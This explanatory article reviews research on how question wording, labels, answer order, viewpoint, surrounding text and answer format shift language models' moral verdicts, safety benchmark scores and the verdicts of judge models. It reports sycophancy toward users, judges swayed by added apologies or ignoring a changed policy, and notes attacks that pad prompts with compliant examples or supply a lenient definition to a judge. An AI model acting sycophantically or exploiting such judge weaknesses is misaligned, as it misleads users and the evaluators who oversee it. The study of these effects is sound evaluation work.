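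In the first study, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to 22 dilemmas. Nine set self-interest against the good of a group, and the models were more altruistic than the people. The other 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices at work, and the models showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting. A second study, with 474 people, compared logically equivalent wordings. Most of the models leaned toward answering "no" to either wording, so their advice changed with the wording. People showed no such bias. A third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, found both biases in the models again.

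Asking a question both ways separates a bias toward answering "no" from a bias toward inaction. Suppose a model answers "yes" to leaving the call 20% of the time and "yes" to staying 40% of the time. It then recommends leaving in 20% of replies to the first question and 60% of replies to the second. The average is 40%, so the model leans 10 points toward staying, and the 40-point gap is due to the wording. If it had answered "yes" 30% of the time to each question, it would have recommended leaving in 30% and 70% of replies. It would still have a "no" bias, but the average would be 50%, so it would not lean toward inaction.

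Only the "no" bias is clearly an effect of format. A model that prefers inaction could give the same verdict in every wording, and many people think causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent it. The clinic assistant's preference for silence because it requires no action is a fault only if the difference between acting and not acting doesn't matter morally here.

According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, Cheung and colleagues also looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: one without further training, one trained as a chatbot, and one trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong omission and yes/no biases. This is good evidence that chatbot training can cause them, though it comes from one family of models. The "no" bias seems weaker overall in the two newer models tested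 in Huang's *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026). Huang attributes such biases to how the question is asked, not to changes in moral judgment.

### "Right?" and "maybe?"

A doctor who wants to send the letter may ask the assistant to confirm that it is a good idea. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, studied such requests in 106 models released over about four years, up to autumn 2026. The questions covered 20 personal decisions, such as what to call a cat or which job to take, and the models could reply only "yes" or "no". Parikh asked about both options in each decision, so a model's preference for one of them cancels out. The table shows how often the models said "yes" on average.

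| Question | Neutral | Ending in "right?" | Ending in "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | 54% | 75% |

For each wording, all but one to three models agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?", and the difference was statistically significant in about 90 models.

A model can agree with both options without contradicting itself. In the first row, the models said "yes" to 68% of the "maybe?" questions. An average above 50% means that they sometimes endorsed both names, although only one can be the better choice. But "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can also mean that Luna might be better, which may be true of either name. "Should I go with Luna?" leaves less room for this reading, and the gap was smaller for that wording, at 21 points instead of 27.

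Newer models tend to agree less when the user adds "right?". Compared with the neutral question in the first row, this raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 7 in Claude 3 Haiku, but lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol and 39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. When the user instead wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. The user's preference is equally clear in both versions, so the models seem to be reacting to the phrase "right?" and not to pressure in general, which might well make a good adviser more careful.

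The trend also depends on the neutral question used as the baseline. When Parikh used "Should I go with Luna?", the "right?" wording lowered agreement in both old and new models. Depending on the baseline, a tester who used only one could conclude either that models had become resistant to leading questions or that they always had been.

Choices between cat names are not safety verdicts, and they are closer to ties than most questions about harm. The results still add to the evidence about training. Parikh tested four series of open models at different stages of training, and in all four a clear gap between "maybe?" and "right?" appeared only after training as an assistant, ranging from 10 to 28 points.

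### Labels and order

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) tested the effect of labels and order on the Moral Machine, a large set of dilemmas in which a driverless car's brakes have failed and the model must choose which group of people or animals dies. The original prompt called the two outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2". The table shows how often models chose a different outcome after a change to that prompt.

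| Change | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels become (A) and (B) | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| Labels change places | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| Outcomes change places | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| Two vertical bars separate the instructions from the cases | 25% | 12% | 28% | 11% |
| "Respond with one word only" becomes "Can you respond with one word only?" | 69% | 9% | 30% | 11% |

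These figures include random variation, because the models ran at temperature 0.6. But the flip rate between two formats is always at least their average noise floor, so for Llama 3.1 70B, the noise floors of the original prompt and the version with bars average at most 11%. Unless swapping the labels made the model much noisier, most of the 37% in the second row is due to the swap.

Some flips reflect a preference for a label or position rather than a new judgement about who should die. Llama 2 mostly chose "Case 1" in the original prompt. When the labels were (A) and (B) and the prompt forbade replies beginning with "I" to prevent refusals, its valid answers were always "(B)". Almost 97% of its choices changed, but only because it had switched from favouring one label to favouring another. Mistral usually chose the same outcome when the labels swapped places and the other outcome when the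 outcomes swapped places. A position effect fits this pattern better than the favourite label Oh and Demberg suggest, since Mistral kept choosing whatever stood in the same place on the list.

A bias toward one answer can look like a moral preference. An earlier study by Kazuhiro Takemoto used a program that distributed outcomes unevenly between the two cases. In choices between old and young people, "Case 1" favoured the old about three times in four, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to value old people's lives more. When Oh and Demberg balanced the cases, some models' apparent preferences disappeared, though larger models, including GPT-4, still had some fairly consistent ones.

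Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer across all 16 versions of the prompt for only 12.6% of the dilemmas, and the smaller models did so for 1.3% or less. This is a demanding standard, because if each of 15 changes independently reversed a fifth of the answers, only 0.8¹⁵, or 3.5%, would stay the same in every version. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and three of them are small.

Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, tested more models and directly measured their biases toward particular labels and positions. When told to pick any of four meaningless labels, one version of Cohere's Command model chose "RV" in 47 of 48 valid replies, wherever it appeared in the list. Grok 3 chose the first label all 50 times. Any label was an acceptable answer here, but the same biases could decide a model's verdict on a close moral question.

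They then gave 41 model versions 60 reasoning questions four times: in the original form, with new labels, in a new order, and in the original form again. Subtracting the changes between the two identical runs from the changes seen with new labels or a new order gives the effect of the format.

| Model versions | Excess from new labels | Excess from new order |
|---|---|---|
| 18 at temperature 0 | 6.7 points | 8.2 points |
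| 10 others at temperature 0 | 11.8 points | 16.6 points |
| 13 with no temperature setting | 0.7 points | 0.6 points |

The last group shows that labels and order can have little effect. The three groups contain different models, so the temperature setting may not explain the differences between them. Satla and Nagaraj also subtract only the noise in the original format, so the excess would be too large if the new format were noisier.

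Changing the labels can change a model's answers without changing its accuracy. GPT-4o got 39 of 50 reasoning questions right both before and after the labels changed, but 11 of its answers were different: five went from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. Repeating the original prompt changed only four answers. The effects could be larger on contested moral questions, which have no agreed correct answer.

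### Viewpoint and instructions

Format changes are hard to rank across studies that use different cases. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva made several kinds of change to the same cases, 2,939 posts from early 2025 on the "Am I the asshole?" forum. Four models classed each post as the fault of the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or as needing more information.

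For each post, the most common verdict in three identical runs served as the reference. The models then judged 11 altered versions:

- three with a surface edit, such as an added remark about the weather;
- six with a sentence meant to persuade, such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here";
- two with a different viewpoint, one told in the third person and one in the first person without the forum's language.

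In a separate test, van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed only the instructions that came with 100 posts. In one version, the models had to explain their verdict before giving it. In another, the instructions were in the system message, where developers put standing rules. In the third, the models got the post with no instructions. The table gives the flip rates.

| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B | All |
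|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (three runs not all the same) | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| Surface edit | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Persuasive sentence | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| Viewpoint | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% | 22.8% |
| Instructions in system message | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% | 22.5% |
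| No instructions | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% | 55.0% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the surface edits fall largely within the noise, which is probably a little generous. To set their noise floor, they counted a post if any of three runs differed, but they ran each altered version only once. If a post has two plausible verdicts, a single new run will differ from the most common verdict only a third to two thirds as often as three runs will fail to agree. The comparable noise is therefore about 3 to 5.5%, so the surface edits may have flipped 2 to 5% of verdicts beyond chance. For GPT-4.1, the flips exceeded even the higher three-run floor. Some of the flips may have been justified, since one of the edits removed a whole sentence.

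The persuasive sentences sometimes hurt the narrator. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea even though caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models said no one was at fault. When the post ended with his denial of wrongdoing instead of his question, three models blamed him. Across all posts, sentences of self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 points, and sentences reporting that other people blamed the narrator raised it by 4.3 points. The models were therefore not simply siding with the narrator. It is debatable whether a denial of wrongdoing is evidence of guilt.

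Changing the viewpoint had a clearer effect. The third-person version flipped 27.3% of verdicts and the first-person version 21.3%, and both shifted blame from a single party toward everyone or no one. Both rates are far above any reasonable estimate of the noise. But a new viewpoint can change who seems responsible, so some of these flips may be defensible.

A verdict that changes because the same instructions moved to the system message is much harder to defend. That move flipped 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude's. Each figure comes from only 100 posts, so a gap of a few points between models means little, but this gap is large. The sample also exaggerates how often the instructions matter in ordinary use, because it contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict. In the full set, 56% of verdicts blamed only the other party, and those were the most stable. The rates for instructions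 and for viewpoint are therefore not directly comparable.

When the models received no instructions, they mostly gave advice and sympathy. Of these replies, 21% contained no verdict and 9% blamed only the narrator, compared with 38% when the models had to give a verdict first. Many of these differences are not contradictions, because someone can comfort a friend without declaring the friend innocent. The comparison also depends on another model, which sorted the advice into verdicts. When two people sorted a sample of the replies, they agreed on only 66% of them, or 89% when they had to decide only whether the narrator was at fault.

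This affects the paper's most striking figure, that only 35.7% of model-case pairs received the same verdict in all three ways of asking, because one of the three was the version with no instructions. When all the formats demanded a verdict, 64.8% of verdicts on the unaltered posts stayed the same. That is still low, since changing the format gives the model no new information about the case.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four models that reason before answering: o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and Claude with extended thinking. These models flipped 19.4% of their verdicts on average. This sample also had an unusually large share of fragile cases, but the result gives no sign that reasoning had solved the problem for models from early 2025.

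### Examples and surrounding text

An assistant that searches files or the web will read a lot of text that should not affect its verdict. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, call it passive exposure when a model comes across text during a task without being told to follow or endorse it. They gave eight models 24 everyday workplace decisions, each between a more cautious and a less cautious action. Without any added text, the models chose the less cautious action 43% of the time. Adding accounts of defects and delays lowered this by 25 percentage points on average, and adding accounts of reliable performance raised it by 25.

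Some of the largest shifts came from fairly recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious action about half the time before reading the bad news and almost never afterward. Claude Opus 4.7 moved by about 40 points in each direction. Random draws cannot explain shifts this large. Each model answered each of the 24 questions 120 times per condition, with ten samples for each combination of six prompt formats and two answer orders. That gives 2,880 answers per condition, so the standard error from random draws is below one percentage point.

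The models might have had a good reason to respond to stories about defects, since such stories could be evidence that defects are common. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu ruled out this justification in another experiment by using questions with a correct answer. Five open models had to find the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. The prompt also included reviews of features not on the list, such as packaging. These reviews more than doubled the probability of choosing the wrong product. Praise for the wrong product raised the probability of choosing it by 19 points, and criticism raised it by 17. Mentioning a product therefore mattered much more than whether the review praised or criticised it.

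Unrelated text also affected judgments of fact. After reading about everyday activities, the same five models became more likely to accept false claims about wind energy. Their acceptance of true claims hardly changed, but it was already about 89% and had little room to rise. For Qwen3-32B, the only model tested with its thinking mode both on and off, good news about reliable performance shifted choices by 24 points more with thinking on.

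None of these tasks asked for a moral verdict. But the clinic's assistant may well read a patient's whole file before it answers, and the file may contain an account of someone else's accident. Irrelevant stories changed moral choices in Shaw and colleagues' study, and the results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7 suggest that irrelevant text can affect newer models too, at least when it concerns the same kind of decision.

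Few-shot examples can also affect a verdict, but they are harder to dismiss as irrelevant. If three solved privacy dilemmas before the clinic's question each end in "no", the model may treat them as precedents, which could be what the developer wants. Or it may just become more likely to write "no", as GPT-3 tended to repeat common labels in 2021. That evidence came from tasks such as sorting film reviews, so it is a weak guide to how strongly examples sway a current model's ratings of harm.

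A tester can tell the two explanations apart by rewording the three example dilemmas to ask whether disclosure would be wrong, so that each ends in "yes". The examples still forbid disclosure, so a model that treats them as precedents should answer "no" when asked whether the clinic's assistant may tell the employer, while a model that copies the most common answer will say "yes". The difference also matters for security, because attackers sometimes fill a prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

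### Why close cases flip most

Trivial edits and new labels now have little effect on some models, but changes to the viewpoint, instructions or surrounding text can still have a large one. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the case. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, changes to the text flipped verdicts that blamed everyone or no one about 2.7 times as often as verdicts that blamed one side. Oh and Demberg found that models were very inconsistent when somebody had to die either way, but the same models were highly accurate across versions of the prompt when the choice was simply between killing people and sparing them.

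Huang's formula helps to explain this. Let *p* be the probability that the assistant permits the disclosure. A small push of size *m* from the format changes *p* by about

*m* × *p*(1 − *p*) / *s*,

where *s* again measures how gradually the verdict changes with the stance. The noise floor is 2*p*(1 − *p*). Both contain *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.05 when *p* is 95%. A close case is therefore about five times as sensitive to a small push as a fairly clear one, and about five times as noisy.

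If this is right, the cases where a model's verdict varies from run to run should be the ones where it flips when the format changes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this by having each model judge 200 posts 15 times. They used 14 of the runs to measure how much the verdicts varied and the other as the reference for counting flips. The correlation between variation and flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3 (the abstract gives higher figures, 0.37 to 0.71). According to their statistical model, the chance of a flip was 15 to 25% for posts whose verdicts hardly varied and 35 to 55% for posts whose verdicts varied a lot.

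When a model rechecked its conclusion in its written reasoning in all three formats, its verdicts agreed across formats on 38% of posts, compared with 76% when it never rechecked. If one model rechecked its conclusion on a post, the others usually did too. This suggests that the post was hard to judge, so rechecking probably did not cause the disagreement.

A tester could therefore find many fragile cases, though not all, by repeating one question several times without any new formats. Suppose the model leans slightly toward telling the employer (θ = 0.1), the format pushes with a strength of 0.2, and the model is very decisive (*s* = 0.02). It permits the disclosure almost every time in one format and less than 1% of the time in the other, so repeating the question in either format would make the verdict look steady. Of the models van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested, GPT-4.1 comes closest to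 this pattern. It gave the same verdict in all three identical runs on 96% of posts, but changed its verdict 17% of the time when the viewpoint changed.

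## Multiple-choice tests, free answers and judge models

Developers and regulators mostly see benchmark scores rather than individual verdicts. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Many safety benchmarks use multiple choice because a simple program can mark it, but most users write to a model in their own words and get a written answer. A multiple-choice score reliably predicts what those users will see only if the format makes little difference to the model's verdicts.

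Small differences in procedure can change the results even of mathematics tests. Gringras's post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026) describes a joint exercise from late 2024 in which government AI institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore gave one model the same mathematics benchmark with the same kind of prompt, and each got a different result. They traced the differences to how their programs extracted the answers and how long they let the answers be. Gringras also looked at major developers' model cards, the documents in which they publish test results, and found none that stated the answer format of the safety tests.

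### A scaffold that lost the answer options

Gringras originally wanted to study scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times and combine the results. Six models (Mistral Large 2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2) answered questions from four benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds:

- BBQ has 800 questions about short passages that tempt the model to rely on a stereotype.
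- TruthfulQA has 817 questions, many of them about common misconceptions.
- XSTest and OR-Bench together supplied 500 requests, of which a model should refuse 125 and help with 375.
- The sycophancy test has 500 opinion questions from users who make their own views clear.

Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis in advance, but added the sycophancy test later, after realising that the questions first chosen to measure sycophancy tested factual knowledge instead. The study produced 60,112 scored answers.

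When the models answered directly, 75.9% of their answers counted as safe. The figure was 75.1% with a scaffold that let the model use simple tools, and 75.0% with one in which a second copy of the model criticised the first draft. It fell to 68.6% with the third scaffold, map-reduce, in which the model splits a question into parts, answers each part in a separate call, and combines the answers in a last call.

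Splitting the question had removed the answer options. Gringras recorded what each call received in 150 runs and found signs of answer options in 75 of the original questions, but in only 8 of the 423 prompts for the separate parts. The last call still received the full question, so it had to match a free discussion to a list of options that the earlier calls had not received. An outside tester would not have noticed, because the system still answered a multiple-choice question with a letter.

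Gringras then put the options back into every prompt and reran 200 questions on five models. This recovered 91% of the drop for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none for Llama 4. The new prompts also told the model to consider the options, and that instruction may account for some of the recovery. Still, removing the options probably explains a good part of the drop for most of these models.

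The average also hides large differences between models. Under map-reduce, the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus but rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. Across the five models with usable sycophancy data, it changed by only 0.4 points. Gringras used Opus to build the testing software, which could have favoured that model, but the overall drop under map-reduce was still 5.6 points without Opus, compared with 7.3 with it.

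The instructions inside a scaffold can also change the score. In a test on 300 BBQ questions, Gringras kept the number of calls the same but told the models to look hard for bias. Accuracy fell for all six models, including by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 points for Mistral. The models became too reluctant to answer. When the passage contained the answer, they said it was unknown 31.6% of the time, compared with 9.4% when they answered directly.

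### The same questions with and without options

Because of the lost options, Gringras tested the effect of format directly. Five of the models, all but Gemini, answered 220 questions both as multiple choice and in their own words, giving 4,400 answers in total. The gaps of 5 to 20 points mentioned at the start come from this smaller experiment. The table shows the share of answers that counted as safe or correct.

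| Test | Questions | Multiple choice | Free answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The format also affected which model looked best. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 beat Opus by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple choice, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% in free answers. A company that wanted the less sycophantic model would have chosen differently depending on the test.

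Removing the answer options can make a model look safer or less safe, depending on how it is done. DeepSeek's answers to the BBQ questions were all safe when it answered freely, without ever being given options. But when map-reduce removed the options partway through the task and then required a letter, DeepSeek's rate of biased choices on ambiguous passages rose from 2.7% to 28.9%.

### Why the gap may lie in the scoring

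A program can check multiple-choice answers against an answer key, but it can't check free answers that way. Gringras therefore had a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, mark the free answers, with separate instructions for each benchmark. The differences in the table reflect both the format and the marking.

Suppose the clinic's assistant sides with the patient in 60 of 100 A/B questions. When it answers freely, it sides with the patient in 60 cases, permits disclosure in 25 and stays vague in 15. If the judge counts a vague answer as safe, the score rises from 60% to 75%, although the assistant sided with the patient equally often in both formats.

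We therefore can't conclude from the 19.6-point gap that models are less sycophantic when they write freely, or that multiple choice makes them look worse than they are. In the earlier post, Gringras argued that lenient marking was unlikely to explain the gap because the scores for facts about AI and general knowledge did not rise. That is evidence against a judge that was lenient about everything, but the judge had different instructions for each benchmark, so it could have been lenient about sycophancy and strict about facts. The October 2026 version of the paper is more cautious and attributes the gap to measurement rather than to the models' underlying safety.

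Vague answers explain only part of the gap on BBQ. Some passages don't contain the answer, so a model that declines to answer is right. On the 28 questions whose passages did contain it, free answers still scored 99.3%, compared with 91.1% for multiple choice. The size of the BBQ gap depends heavily on how Gringras processed the data. It was 16.2 points in the earlier post and 4.8 in the October paper, because the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% to 94.3% while the free-answer score stayed at 99.2%.

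The scoring method can also reverse conclusions about refusals. Gringras found that a program searching for typical refusal phrases would have created, reversed or overstated four of five findings from the judge model.

A tester could reduce this problem by scoring both formats the same way. For example, they could replace each chosen letter with the sentence it stands for, mix these sentences with the free answers, and have people mark them all without knowing the original format. The free answers would need a length limit, because the multiple-choice sentences would otherwise be easy to recognise by their shortness.

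### Values in the abstract and in dilemmas

Researchers also compare the values a model states in the abstract with those it favours in a concrete dilemma. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, derived 16 values from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI had published. To rank the values, they asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,200 questions, such as which of two values was more important to uphold. They also gave the models AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 stories in which an AI system must choose between two actions. A value won a point when the model chose an action which that value supported, and the wins and losses produced a second ranking.

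The two rankings hardly agreed. Both models ranked privacy 14th of 16 when asked about values in the abstract, but first when they chose actions. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. Its formula, when there are no ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a value's two ranks and *n* is the number of values. Privacy moved 13 places, which by itself lowers the correlation by 6 × 169 / 4,080, or about 0.25. With only 16 values, a correlation has to be beyond about 0.5 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The results are therefore compatible with the two rankings being unrelated, which would still make stated values useless for predicting choices.

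This mismatch isn't necessarily a contradiction, because an abstract question doesn't specify how much privacy is at stake. Someone can rank care above privacy in general and still refuse to reveal a patient's diagnosis for a small benefit. The choices in the dilemmas are still answers to hypothetical questions, although people often call them revealed preferences.

Much of the mismatch may come from forcing the model to choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 24 models, but sometimes let them answer that two options were equal or that it depends. When the models could give these neutral answers to the abstract questions but still had to choose in the dilemmas, the rankings agreed much better. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Neutral answers removed the comparisons on which the models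 had no strong view, so the ranking reflected only their stronger preferences.

When the models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, and some models gave few other answers, so few choices remained to rank. The drop therefore does not show that the models' stated values and their choices conflicted. A developer could report that the same model's values match its choices well, poorly or not at all, depending on where the test allowed neutral answers.

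Mahajan and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues (2025) found models moved from "protective" values, such as preventing harm, to "personal" values, such as respecting a user's autonomy, when they could write freely instead of picking one of two options. Liu and colleagues used their ConflictScope method, which generates situations where two values conflict. If the same happened at the clinic, an assistant that ticked "may not tell" on a form might be more willing to help a doctor who asked it to draft the letter. This is worrying for developers because ordinary use is more like the doctor's request than the form.

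One way to try to close the gap is to tell the model which values to put first. Mahajan and colleagues report that in a study by Liu and colleagues, this improved agreement with the intended ranking by about 23% for a set of three values but only 4% for a set of six. When Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own stated ranking of 16 values, it rarely helped, and it made every Claude model less consistent.

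*SameFact* (2026) tested six models on 300 pairs of situations that were identical except for one fact that made an action safe or unsafe. In the clinic's case, this could be whether the patient had consented. All six models responded less to the fact when choosing what to do next than when judging whether the action was safe. The size of the reduction varied across 24 combinations of model and type of fact, and their ranking by sensitivity in judgments correlated at only 0.47 with their ranking by sensitivity in actions. A developer therefore can't predict how sensitive a model's actions will be to a fact by subtracting a fixed amount from the sensitivity of its judgments.

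### What models do with a way out

Whether models use a neutral option seems to depend on what it offers. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), models could favour themselves, favour others or pick a "balanced" option, and every model picked the balanced one every time. The researchers then removed it so that the answers would vary. But in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), where models could choose a coin flip to decide who should receive an organ, they did so far less often than people did.

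These results are compatible. Splitting the benefit between two people is often the best answer, and "it depends" is a reasonable answer to most moral questions. Flipping a coin for a kidney means treating the two patients as equally deserving. A tester who wants to know whether a model is undecided should therefore offer an option that expresses only indecision.

Adding a neutral option also doesn't necessarily change the other answers. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added one to several tests of social bias and found that it rarely shifted the models' preferences between groups by more than 5 points. When models didn't choose the neutral option, they favoured much the same groups as they did without it. On these tests, the forced choices seem to have reflected real leanings, even if weak ones.

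### When no option is a refusal

Multiple-choice versions of harmful requests often leave out refusal as an option. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that models refuse less often when the options don't include a refusal than when they do.

This could reflect a change in the available actions rather than in the model's values. Suppose the clinic's software asks whether to inform the employer by letter, telephone or email. If the assistant answers "letter", it may have picked the most discreet of the three without approving of informing the employer at all.

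Even with this list, the model can still refuse by writing that the clinic should not tell the employer at all, but it must now disobey an instruction about the form of its answer to do so. Let *h* be how strongly the model prefers refusing to helping, and *c* how strongly it prefers to follow the required format. In a free answer, it refuses whenever *h* is above 0. If the list contains no refusal, it refuses only when *h* is greater than *c*. Adding a refusal to the list removes the conflict, so the model again refuses whenever *h* is above 0.

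The model can therefore refuse less often even though its attitude to the harm stays the same. This is only a partial defence, because how much harm a model will accept to give a tidy answer also reflects its values. Following the format may be reasonable when the harm is trivial, but when the harm is serious, *h* should be far greater than *c*, and a model that still follows the format has its priorities wrong.

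A tester can learn more by asking the assistant separately whether the clinic may tell the employer. If it still says no, its verdict on disclosure hasn't changed, and it answered "letter" because it was pressed to pick an option. But this doesn't help the patient if the software has already sent the letter. A safety test should therefore count the answer as permission when software will act on it, even if a study of the model's values should not.

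Regulators face a related problem with tests of dangerous knowledge such as WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark covering biology, chemistry and computer security. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) points out that a high score can show what a model knows without showing whether it would refuse to explain it to a user who asked. A model that refuses in conversation may still have the knowledge, so a regulator who needs to know about both knowledge and refusal should test for each.

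### Rewording the judge's instructions

Free answers avoid some of these problems, but someone has to score them, and large tests usually use a judge model. The judge also gives a safety verdict, which can depend on how its instructions are worded. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' responses to 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same responses under 12 versions of its instructions, all of which defined harm in the same way. The table gives the lowest and highest share of responses it classed as harmful.

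| Model that responded | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

In some versions the judge had to examine each claim in a response, and in others it had to assess the response as a whole. Some versions also gave the judge the role of an expert. These differences mattered less than the exact wording. Across three versions that all required a claim-by-claim assessment by an expert, DeepSeek's rate ranged from 13.3% to 33.3%. The judge was a "senior AI safety evaluator" in one of the mild versions and a "seasoned content safety specialist" in the strict one, with no obvious reason for the second to be so much stricter.

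Zhang ran each judgment only once, but random variation would mostly cancel out over 400 responses and could hardly produce a 24-point difference. A larger limitation is that no humans labelled the responses, so we don't know which version was most accurate.

On copyright requests, the share of responses judged harmful varied by 39.6 points between versions. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, and harassment did not vary at all. When each category's variation is weighted by its number of requests, copyright accounts for about four fifths of the total. Larsen also found that refusals of copyright requests were especially unstable. Whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful is often debatable, so these are probably close cases for both the judge and the responding model. The judge was much steadier on requests about weapons or cybercrime.

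Each of Gringras's free-answer scores relies on one set of instructions for the judge. In Zhang's study, rewording such instructions moved one model's score by 24 points but GPT-4.1's by only 2. The 19.6-point difference between free answers and multiple choice could therefore come largely from the instructions, or it could come from the format.

### Apologies that fool the judge

A judge can also respond to irrelevant features of the text. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. They added an apology to the start of a response, left the harmful content in place, and asked which version was safer. The right answer was that they were equally safe. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always preferred the apologetic version, which won 97 percentage points more often than it lost. Cohere's Command R preferred the version without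 the apology by 49 points, while the larger Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

The effect was smaller in a more realistic test, where the judges compared responses from two different models. Adding an apology to one model's responses changed its win rate by up to 15 points, and swapping the order of the two responses changed it by up to 29 points.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judge models that agreed more with people were not necessarily harder to fool. Safe responses are often refusals that begin with an apology, so a judge that merely checked for apologies would agree with people on ordinary data and fail only when a harmful response contained one. Combining the verdicts of several judges helped but did not remove the problem. These judges date from 2024, so current ones may well be harder to fool.

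### Judges that ignore a new policy

A judge is unreliable if its verdicts change too easily, but also if they stay the same when the safety policy changes. A crisis helpline may want its software to let through every message about self-harm, while a children's website may want to block any mention of sex. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges policies of this sort. One policy counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted any mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, even in neutral information.

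On prompts in four languages, the new policies should have changed over 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5% on average. Removing the original policy made almost no difference to their accuracy. They seem to have been applying a standard from their training that happened to resemble the original policy. A company that writes its own policy into a judge's instructions may therefore be getting verdicts based on another company's policy without knowing it.

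The judges could follow the instructions. When Alloula and colleagues asked them to sort the same texts into classes 1 and 2, with the same definitions but no mention of safety, they changed their verdicts more than twice as often as when safety was mentioned. Most also applied an absurd policy well, under which only ball sports were unsafe, though the Claude models and some others misclassified 15 to 45% of genuinely harmful texts under it.

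Changing the labels improved the judges' verdicts here, apparently because the meanings of "safe" and "unsafe" learned in training interfered with the definitions in the prompt. A judge that gave the same verdicts under both sets of labels would be more consistent, but it would be better only if those verdicts followed the policy. A judge that applies any definition it is given also carries a risk, because someone could supply a definition that lets harmful text pass.

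Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested for both faults in judges that read records of an AI agent's actions. They reworded a safety policy without changing its meaning, and three people had to agree that each new version was equivalent. They also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed. The second column is the excess over the first.

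| Judge | Same policy repeated | Excess from equivalent wording | Strict policy made lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 32.0% |
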